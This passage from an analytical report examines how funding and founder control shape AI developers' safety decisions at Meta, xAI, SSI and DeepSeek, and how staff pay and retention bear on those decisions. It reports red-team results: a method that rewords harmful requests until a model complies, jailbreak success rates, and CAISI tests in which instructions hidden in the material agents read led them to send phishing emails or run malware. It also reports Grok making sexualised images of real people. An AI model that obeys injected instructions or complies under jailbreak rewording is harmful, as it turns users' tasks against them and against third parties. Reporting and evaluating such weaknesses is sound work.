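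The delay seems to have been real. Meta added a safeguard, and it had a rival market to consider. The delay was also cheap for Meta. Muse subscriptions start at $20 a month, so if a million people would have subscribed from April, waiting five months cost $100 million, or about eight hours of profit at Meta's first-quarter rate. The delay would have been much harder for a start-up whose next funding round depended on the same product. Meta's funding made it easy to wait, and Zuckerberg decided when to end the delay.

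Zuckerberg defended leaving such decisions to each company. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) printed in full, he argued that people would not use agents that disobey them, and that developers face "significant liability if their models cause harm". He said Meta already used outside evaluators and had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to a race for self-improving AI.

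Less than two weeks before the Muse launch, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a case brought by several states over harm from social media, NDTV reported. That is about two months' profit at the first-quarter rate, enough to get any chief executive's attention. But a settlement that follows years of alleged harm encourages caution slowly, and it does nothing about a danger so large that no company could pay for the damage. Nor can anyone outside Meta enforce the promise about computing power. OpenAI made a more specific promise of computing power to its Superalignment team and, by most accounts, did not keep it.

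### xAI drops its public-benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. The same month he signed an open letter asking every developer to pause training the most powerful models for six months. CNBC found from state records that xAI had given up its benefit status by 9 May 2024. The company had not announced the change, and Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

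Later that month xAI closed a $6 billion funding round, so investors may have preferred an ordinary company. But no investor is known to have asked for one, and Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation. The status would probably not have restrained Musk much, because enforcing it is generally up to shareholders and directors, and he controlled both the company and the board.

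### Grok 4 and its late model card

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI removed the posts, blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions and later apologised. It launched its new model, Grok 4, on the evening of 9 July. Users soon noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

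xAI published no system card with Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the company's approach "completely irresponsible". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not released the results. It published them six weeks after the launch, on 20 August. OpenAI had taken longer over GPT-4o's card and Google about three weeks over Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so late reporting was not peculiar to companies with a controlling founder.

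The same day, xAI issued a revised safety framework, more than three months after its own deadline. One limit required a model's lying rate to stay below 50% on a test of whether it will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 had scored 43%, according to its model card, and Grok 4.1, released that November, scored 49% with reasoning switched on. A limit set just above a model's existing score will seldom delay a release. xAI deserves some credit for publishing both the limit and the scores, because nobody outside the company could otherwise have compared them.

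### The image scandal

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to make them look nearly naked. Some did the same with pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator shortly before the scandal. In public he said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two days, and Britain and California opened investigations. By 15 January xAI had announced that it would stop everyone, including subscribers, from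 using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok a few weeks later could still get it to make sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it those people had not consented.

Investors did nothing visible to speed up xAI's changes. On 6 January, while the scandal was in the news worldwide, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, more than it had originally sought. The timing of the changes fits government pressure much better than investor pressure. SpaceX later warned in a filing that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery could cause "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

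Musk gave up images of real people but kept a permissive rule for other images. In March he announced that Grok's image generator would allow whatever an R-rated film allows, PC Gamer reported. He made the choice himself and announced it in a sentence. The policy has some logic, since film ratings are familiar and adults can watch what they like.

### SpaceX pays the bills

SpaceX bought xAI in an all-stock deal on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled both companies. After the merger, xAI no longer had to raise its own funding rounds from investors, and its new parent had a profitable satellite internet business, Starlink. xAI's position became more like DeepMind's inside Alphabet, except that xAI's founder also ran the parent company.

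xAI's parent, SpaceX, was far less rich than Alphabet. Its AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Starlink's adjusted profit for 2025 was $7.1 billion, Semafor reported. About three-quarters of SpaceX's capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to AI. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) quotes the prospectus figures as $7.7 billion for AI, $1.1 billion for rockets and $1.3 billion for Starlink.

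SpaceX's IPO in June filled the gap. The company sold 555.6 million shares at $135, raising $75 billion, and finished its first day of trading worth $2.1 trillion, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk’s SpaceX pops 20%* (2026). SpaceX confirmed that the banks exercised their full option to buy more shares, which brought the total to about $86 billion. Capital spending and losses on AI came to about $10 billion in the first quarter, and at that pace the IPO money alone would last about two years. SpaceX could also draw on Starlink's profits and on the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic had agreed to pay it for computing, a contract noted in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

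Going public required SpaceX to tell investors about legal risks that xAI had been able to keep private. It warned them that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators and damage its reputation. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that by December 2025 the company had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. SpaceX promised to "vigorously defend itself", according to dev.ua. The reserve is less than 1% of what SpaceX raised in the IPO, so these lawsuits alone were unlikely to change how xAI built its products.

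### Grok after the flotation

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and Grok 4.1 in November, at intervals of four to five months. After the flotation, it released Grok 4.5 to the public on 9 July 2026, a date Musk had announced in advance, as PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The 34-day gap may not mean that xAI was working faster, because 4.6 was a smaller step than Grok 4 had been, and xAI must have begun work on 4.5 before the flotation.

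On 10 November Grok 4.8 was still in training. Musk blamed the delay on technical work, including cleaning data and rewriting software, and did not mention safety. He said the model would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Few chief executives of newly listed companies would praise a competitor's product over their own before launch, but Musk could because shareholders who disliked it had no way to remove him. He also expected Grok 5 within two or three months, having once promised it for the end of 2025. The releases since June thus show no steady change of pace that the flotation could explain.

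There is no good evidence that xAI became more open about its safety tests either. Securities law required SpaceX to describe its lawsuits and risks, but it does not require a company to publish the results of its model safety tests. California's frontier AI law has required large developers to report such results since January 2026. If xAI's model cards have improved since June, the California law is a more likely cause than the new shareholders.

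### Depending on one person's judgement

A founder who controls his company cannot use investor pressure to excuse loosening a rule. OpenAI's managers can say that investors would not otherwise have funded the mission. Zuckerberg cannot say that about Meta's chatbot rules, and since the merger Musk cannot say it about Grok, because shareholders could not have forced either man to release anything sooner.

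In the delay model, a founder's own losses are only a fraction of the company's. If a postponed product cost each company $1 billion in value, Zuckerberg would lose about $130 million and Musk about $400 million, which neither would notice much. Each is therefore unusually free to act on his beliefs about the harm or to ignore it. Such companies would probably change their rules when the founder changes his mind, rather than be consistently cautious or reckless.

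Meta has been both permissive and cautious under the same owner and with the same source of money. It let chatbots flirt with children, then held back an agent for five months. It also gave away its best models and then closed them. xAI has varied less, leaning towards permissiveness throughout. A founder's stated beliefs seem to be a poor guide to how his company will behave. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, yet xAI published less about its safety tests in 2025 than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

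A defender of founder control would argue that one accountable person makes better decisions than a committee. Zuckerberg could postpone Muse without persuading investors or waiting for rivals to agree. Wang said in September that Meta had "not yet had to pause" its work but had spent more on safety so that it would not need to. A weakness of this arrangement is that Zuckerberg also judges whether that spending is enough.

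Control of the votes does not protect a founder from all outside pressure, either. Reporters got Meta to change its chatbot rules, and governments got xAI to restrict Grok's images. OpenAI was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use, so it threatened to cut off a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the plan in December 2026 under an agreement with stronger protections for its models. In each case an outsider knew of a problem or suspected one, and had some way to penalize the company for it. Outsiders would have no such chance to act on a dangerous ability that appeared only in internal tests, and Zuckerberg or Musk would decide whether it delayed a release.

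## Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek, funded without early sales

Zuckerberg and Musk can outvote their shareholders, but both still have products to sell. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and DeepSeek started with backers who did not ask for early revenue. If commercial pressure is the main reason developers take risks, these two companies should be among the most cautious.

### A start-up with no product

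Ilya Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Sutskever had left OpenAI a month earlier, six months after voting to dismiss Altman. The founders said that SSI would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes the plan as going straight to superintelligence with no products along the way.

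SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation. Within months, investors were putting in about $2 billion more at a $30 billion valuation, although the company had only about 20 employees, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that by April 2025 SSI was valued at $32 billion and had raised more than $3 billion in total.

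James Cham of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which did not invest, called SSI "super-high risk" but thought it might give investors a part in changing the world. If SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, a 3.2% chance of success would justify a $32 billion valuation, ignoring later share sales and the years of waiting. A chatbot earning $100 million a year would hardly change that calculation, so these investors have little reason to push for one.

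SSI's investors have a very strong reason to want superintelligence. In the delay model, the cost of delay, *C*, is close to zero while SSI has nothing to sell, but it would jump once SSI had built what its investors paid for. For an investor who wants a return of 20% a year, a one-month delay to a $1 trillion payoff costs about $15 billion. SSI's funding therefore relieves the pressure on early decisions but not on the last one, which would be the most dangerous.

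SSI also lost a founder, despite having patient investors. During a recruitment drive in 2025, Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever turned it down, but Gross left at the end of June and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and said SSI had the computing power and the people it needed.

### Sutskever's doubts and Nvidia's money

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he might change SSI's plan of releasing nothing until it had built superintelligence. He still liked that SSI did not have to compete in the market day to day, because competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time, and he now saw value in letting people use powerful AI before then. He thought people found it hard to imagine such systems without seeing them. He also argued that engineers had made aircraft safer largely by flying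 them and fixing what went wrong.

Altman and Brockman made a similar argument after Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, but theirs also supported the company's sales. Sutskever's is more convincing because he had no product to defend when he made it. Even so, a company that might one day need revenue benefits from keeping the option open.

In July 2026 Nvidia took a large stake in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. The deal includes access to Nvidia's next generation of machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price. 余 puts it at $5 billion, which looks high. In late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*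 (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion, which would leave less than $4 billion for Nvidia's investment.

Globes also reported that SSI might be about to unveil its first product. No launch is known to have followed, so SSI entered the last months of 2026 with nothing on the market and many more chips on the way. Nvidia's money cannot have caused Sutskever's doubts, which he had voiced eight months earlier, but it could make a product more necessary. If SSI had been spending $200 million a year on computing, its $7 billion would have lasted 35 years at that rate, but only three and a half years after a tenfold increase. SSI keeps its spending secret, but the more it scales up, the sooner it will need new investors or customers.

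Outsiders can check almost nothing else about the company. SSI discourages employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates have to leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage, JNS reports. SSI had gone two years without a public demonstration when Nvidia invested, and Nvidia did so only after getting "rare access" to the secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). Nvidia is a poor substitute for a safety evaluator, because it supplies the chips SSI will use if the research goes ahead.

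California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so SSI, which sells nothing, is exempt. SSI has not released a model, and the public cannot see what it has trained, how well it guards the results or whether it has ever stopped an experiment because of the risk.

Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in February 2025 after leaving OpenAI, also raised money before it had a product. It raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation, and Murati reportedly kept enough votes to overrule the rest of her board. But she never promised to withhold everything, and in October the company launched Tinker, a service for customising open models. Several co-founders soon left for Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia later provided money and chips to the lab, as it did to SSI, a strategy that 余 describes as tying frontier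 laboratories to its hardware. Although the two labs had similar kinds of investors, Thinking Machines had a product on sale within eight months, while SSI had none after two years.

### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two university classmates, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). High-Flyer, which trades using computer models, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted exports to China, so DeepSeek began with both money and computing power.

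Liang said in an interview translated as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that he set up a separate company because the models had no direct connection to finance. He had talked to venture investors, but he thought a company that put research first would struggle to get their money because they wanted a product soon and eventually needed to sell their stakes.

Investors became much keener on DeepSeek after its R1 model made it famous in January 2025. Tencent and Alibaba were among those that tried to invest, but Liang hesitated to take money that might change DeepSeek's free, open models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by GZERO Media. In a 2024 interview, he had said that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips rather than money. In MR Online's translation, he says the company wanted to take part in global innovation and was not after "quick profits".

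DeepSeek's funding also influenced whom it hired. Liang argued in 2023 that a company with short-term goals should look for experienced people, while one with long-term goals could put ability and curiosity first. DeepSeek filled most of its core technical jobs with recent graduates and people a year or two into their careers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later found that more than half of the researchers behind its papers had never left China to study or work.

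These recruits had unusual freedom. Liang said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that anyone with a good idea could use the company's computing clusters at any time. Remarks attributed to him in 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) describe a company with no performance targets and little overtime, where staff spend about half their time on work they choose themselves.

### From V3 and R1 to V4

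DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, which works through problems step by step, 25 days later. It then updated both models but did not release V4 until 24 April 2026 (trend, *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*). Few companies that depend on sales would wait fifteen months to replace the model that made them well known.

As far as outsiders know, DeepSeek did not use the time to make its models safer. It had planned to release a successor to R1 in May 2025. That August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which the Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use. Liang was also dissatisfied with the model's performance, according to The Information. The reported reasons for the delay were technical, as they were for Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. High-Flyer's money allowed Liang to wait for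 a better model, and V4 was the largest model anyone had released for download, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

### Outside investors in 2026

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in the spring of 2026. This broke with Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO", as a Chinese account translated by Sinocism puts it. The company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. Reported valuations range from about 350 billion to 400 billion yuan, probably because some exclude the new money. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, gives the higher figure and says it includes the investment.

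Liang obtained terms that few founders get. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The exception was a state AI fund. It invested directly, kept its votes and could sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the details. The fund paid 1 billion yuan for about 0.25% of the company. That stake is too small to win a vote, but the Chinese state can influence a Chinese company without owning shares.

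In the autumn DeepSeek raised about 100 billion yuan more, twice what it had first sought, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that state-backed institutions took part again. At the implied valuation of $86 billion, the new investors got about 17% of the company. Liang's stake fell by almost exactly that proportion, from 81.65% to 67.4%, which suggests he bought few or none of the new shares. He still holds just over the two-thirds that Chinese company law requires to change the company's articles.

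Liang had several reasons to give up his independence. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told investors computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, and it also mentions pressure from well-funded Chinese rivals. 凤凰网 reported that keeping the team stable was the one thing he could not compromise on, and that he said the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing staff.

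These remarks come from a four-hour meeting with investors that leaked in July. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of a circulating transcript, warns that Liang has not confirmed the transcript. But he briefly suspended the second funding round after comments attributed to him spread online, which suggests he took the leak seriously.

In The Low Down's translation, an investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research with the demands of capital markets, and he answered that "we want it all". He hoped for a few hundred million dollars of business revenue in 2026. If technical progress stopped, he said, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models. He also rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, because DeepSeek would eventually have to cover its own costs.

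Commercial pressure on DeepSeek was growing by late 2026, but from a low level. It had hired a bank to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), and hoped to list in early 2027. If the lock-up holds, the investors from the spring cannot sell before 2031, so they gain little from a rushed release. Liang has far more money at stake than they do. If a delay cut DeepSeek's value by $1 billion, he would lose about $670 million, while Zuckerberg would lose about $130 million from the same drop in Meta's value.

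### How DeepSeek's models did in safety tests

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 within two weeks of its release. They chose 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard collection covering subjects such as cybercrime and illegal activities, and used a program to reword each request until the model complied or the program stopped. R1 complied with all 50. The researchers ran the same attack on models from other developers.

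| Model | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% |

With only 50 requests, a 100% success rate is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%, so the test does not show that R1 was worse than Llama. The results also do not follow funding closely. OpenAI, which needed revenue, made both the best model in the table and one that failed nearly as often as R1.

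Dario Amodei said in February 2025 that a DeepSeek model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, although he did not think the model was dangerous yet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and did not publish the test, so his statement is weaker evidence than Cisco's figures.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. In one test, it gave AI agents an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulation, some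 sent phishing emails or ran malware. In another test, CAISI added a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

Critics thought CAISI had set out to make DeepSeek look bad. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models with their refusals removed, called the report a political attack. He objected that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat without finding any malicious code in the models. At the Trump administration's request, CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, but it ran no equivalent test for American government narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

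Another objection is that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them itself, so it did not test the filters that DeepSeek adds to its own online service. Its results are therefore a good guide to the downloadable models but a poor one to DeepSeek's app. The political objections are strongest against CAISI's choice of tests and the way officials presented them. They are weaker against the jailbreak figure, because Cisco had already found a similar result with a different method and no such instructions from the government.

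DeepSeek published its own safety results in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after it released R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with DeepSeek's filters switched on. Cisco's table roughly supports the comparison with GPT-4o. DeepSeek advised others who offered the model to add similar filters, but it cannot make them do so.

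DeepSeek may test for more than it publishes. It signed Chinese industry safety commitments in December 2024, and the South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that the company evaluated its models internally for extreme risks. It did not release those results. All the published figures above are for models from 2025, and V4 could be better or worse.

### What the founders did with their freedom

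Liang told investors that DeepSeek would make even its strongest model open because he saw no benefit in keeping it closed, according to 凤凰网. That rules out staged releases like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used in 2026 to limit access to their best hacking models. He also estimated that China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States. If he is right, American companies will usually release comparable models first, so a delay by DeepSeek would prevent less harm. But unlike those companies, DeepSeek cannot withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

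ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Liang may worry about them in private, but his investors evidently did not ask. He did discuss hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, and called it a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but did not treat as a priority. A company that depended on business customers would probably have ranked it higher. Amodei argues that customers want reliable, controllable models, which implies that a company without sales pressure can have less reason to be careful as well as less reason to rush.

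Sutskever and Liang both had money that did not depend on early sales, and both wanted to build AI at least as capable as people. Their beliefs explain better than their funding why Sutskever released nothing while Liang gave away DeepSeek's models, although the funding let each of them act on those beliefs. Sutskever's approach keeps SSI's work away from people who might misuse it, but also from independent researchers. Cisco's team said its tests of R1 and the other models cost less than $50, but nobody outside SSI could run such a test on the company's models without its permission.

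## Hiring, pay and departures compared

Safe Superintelligence was small enough for Sutskever to pick people who shared his beliefs. A developer with thousands of employees has to hire more widely and relies more on pay to attract and keep staff. Staff matter to release decisions because they run the safety tests. They can also threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman.

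### Pay in shares

Alphabet and Meta can pay researchers in cash from their profits, or in listed shares that staff can sell soon after receiving them. A private start-up usually has less cash, so it offers shares or options that may become very valuable later. Employees earn these gradually under a vesting schedule, which often runs for four years. Many schedules start with a cliff, a minimum period before any shares vest. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because the company decides who may take part in a tender offer.

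Suppose a researcher joins a start-up with $2 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. After a year, $1.5 million of them are still unvested. If a release slips by three months and the share price falls 10%, her unvested shares lose $150,000 in value, which she may get back once the model comes out. If she resigns because the company refuses to delay an unsafe model, she gives up the whole $1.5 million. Her equity gives her some reason to oppose a delay, but ten times as much reason not to resign if the company refuses one.

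Employees give up more by quitting as their company's value grows. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise on 30 June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Options that staff could already exercise accounted for $50.1 billion of that. The remaining $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, although early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits.

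### Sales staff and safety staff

Developers hire more people to sell products, negotiate contracts and recruit as their revenue grows. SignalFire (2026), a venture firm that tracks careers through online profiles, examined the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Cohere. Human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of the workforce, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%, all higher shares than at the big technology companies. The shares in sales, marketing and design were similar to those at the big companies. SignalFire attributes this hiring to commercial growth, huge computing contracts, lawsuits and competition for staff. The combined figures don't show differences between the six developers, since DeepMind can rely on Google's sales force while Anthropic has to build its own.

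SignalFire has no separate category for safety staff. Job titles don't help much, because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the few published estimates. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He counted only people concerned with long-term dangers.

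Published percentages for safety staff are mostly guesses that depend on whom the author includes. In a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, 16 long-term safety researchers would be 0.8% of the workforce. Also counting 100 employees who test models for misuse and build filters would raise the figure to 5.8%. Both figures would be correct, but comparing one company's narrow count with another's broad one could be misleading.

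### Who stays and who moves

The data company SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees across the industry were still at the same company two years after it hired them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British data company, compared how many people across the industry joined and left research and advanced engineering jobs.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joiners for each leaver (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
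|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |

SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and don't always update. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. The data cover 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had few employees to count. If the group had 150 people, chance could move its retention rate by about six percentage points either way, so Anthropic's lead over DeepMind means little. Its lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. But during the same period, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and the leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, so OpenAI's low figure may reflect those disputes more than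 its funding.

Zeki compiled its sample of 20,900 people at ten companies from public information in August 2026, excluding managers, interns and sales staff. Its ratios exaggerate differences in loyalty because a fast-growing company has many joiners for each leaver even if people leave at an ordinary rate. If 10% of staff left each year at all three laboratories, the growth rates in the table would produce about 16 joiners for each leaver at Anthropic, 11 at OpenAI and 4 at DeepMind. Growth therefore explains much of the gap, but Anthropic's actual ratio is higher than this calculation gives and OpenAI's is much lower, which suggests that Anthropic did lose a smaller share of its people.

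Company size also distorts a popular statistic from SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. If 1% of the staff at a company of 4,000 moved to a company of 500, and 1% of the smaller company's staff moved the other way, the ratio would be 40 people to five, or eight to one, even though staff at both companies were equally likely to move. SignalFire acknowledged that some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

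DeepMind's position has weakened since the spring of 2023, when about 12 people joined it for each one who left. Of the 29 people who wrote its main AlphaFold paper, 13 have now left. Of those who quit DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan that the causes included cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a listing, and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Others missed the old research culture. One former engineer said people had joined a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Alphabet could match most salaries, but it also wanted products in return for funding the lab.

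### Meta's offers and the replies

Altman said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told staff that only a few people in leadership roles got offers of that size, and that the sums combined several kinds of pay. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down half as much before accepting about $250 million over four years, which is less than Meta earned on an average day in early 2026.

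Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Across the company, though, two engineers joined Meta for each one who left that year, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

OpenAI responded with special awards and easier vesting terms. In August 2025, The Verge reported that it was giving many researchers and engineers awards of between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars, paid over two years. OpenAI had already cut its vesting cliff from a year to six months that April, and it abolished the cliff in December, according to The Wall Street Journal. Musk's xAI had made a similar change a few months earlier. OpenAI told staff that new employees should be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

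Ending the vesting cliff has a side effect for safety, because a recruit who discovers something alarming in the third month can leave with some shares instead of none. A recruit who leaves for a competitor that early also keeps some shares.

According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying that large raises for the people Meta had approached would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. He said staff were staying anyway. Loyalty to the mission may explain this, as may the rise in Anthropic's share price. The company's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so, ignoring dilution, unvested shares worth $1 million in the spring were worth nearly $3 million by the autumn, without Anthropic spending any cash on raises.

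### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who left OpenAI could once lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke it. The agreement, which Vox reported on in May 2024, required them never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. OpenAI could also exclude them from tender offers, leaving them with shares that they might be unable to sell for years.

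Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring. He expected to lose about $1.7 million of equity, which by his account was at least 85% of his family's wealth. The day after Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI that power. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested shares. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

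OpenAI's terms are the clearest evidence that equity can discourage dissent, because people had to stay silent to keep theirs. Nobody knows how many kept quiet for that reason. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and every current OpenAI employee among them signed anonymously. Those employees may have feared losing their jobs as much as their shares. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements included similar promises of silence and said it was removing them.

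### Jacob Coxon and the employees' letter

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Indulgexpress, *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*). Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, and Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left with none and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

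Coxon's remark suggests that equity also affects whether outsiders believe dissent. A shareholder who warns that AI is dangerously powerful may also be advertising the company's product, so outsiders have a reason to discount the warning. Coxon was easier to believe because he left before his shares vested.

His resignation shows that unvested equity does not stop everyone from leaving, but his position was unusual. He still owned OpenAI shares from his previous job, and if his Anthropic shares were due to vest evenly over four years, waiting two more months would have secured only an eighth of them. A colleague who had worked there for three years and had a family to support might have far more to lose. Mills noted that researchers who resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

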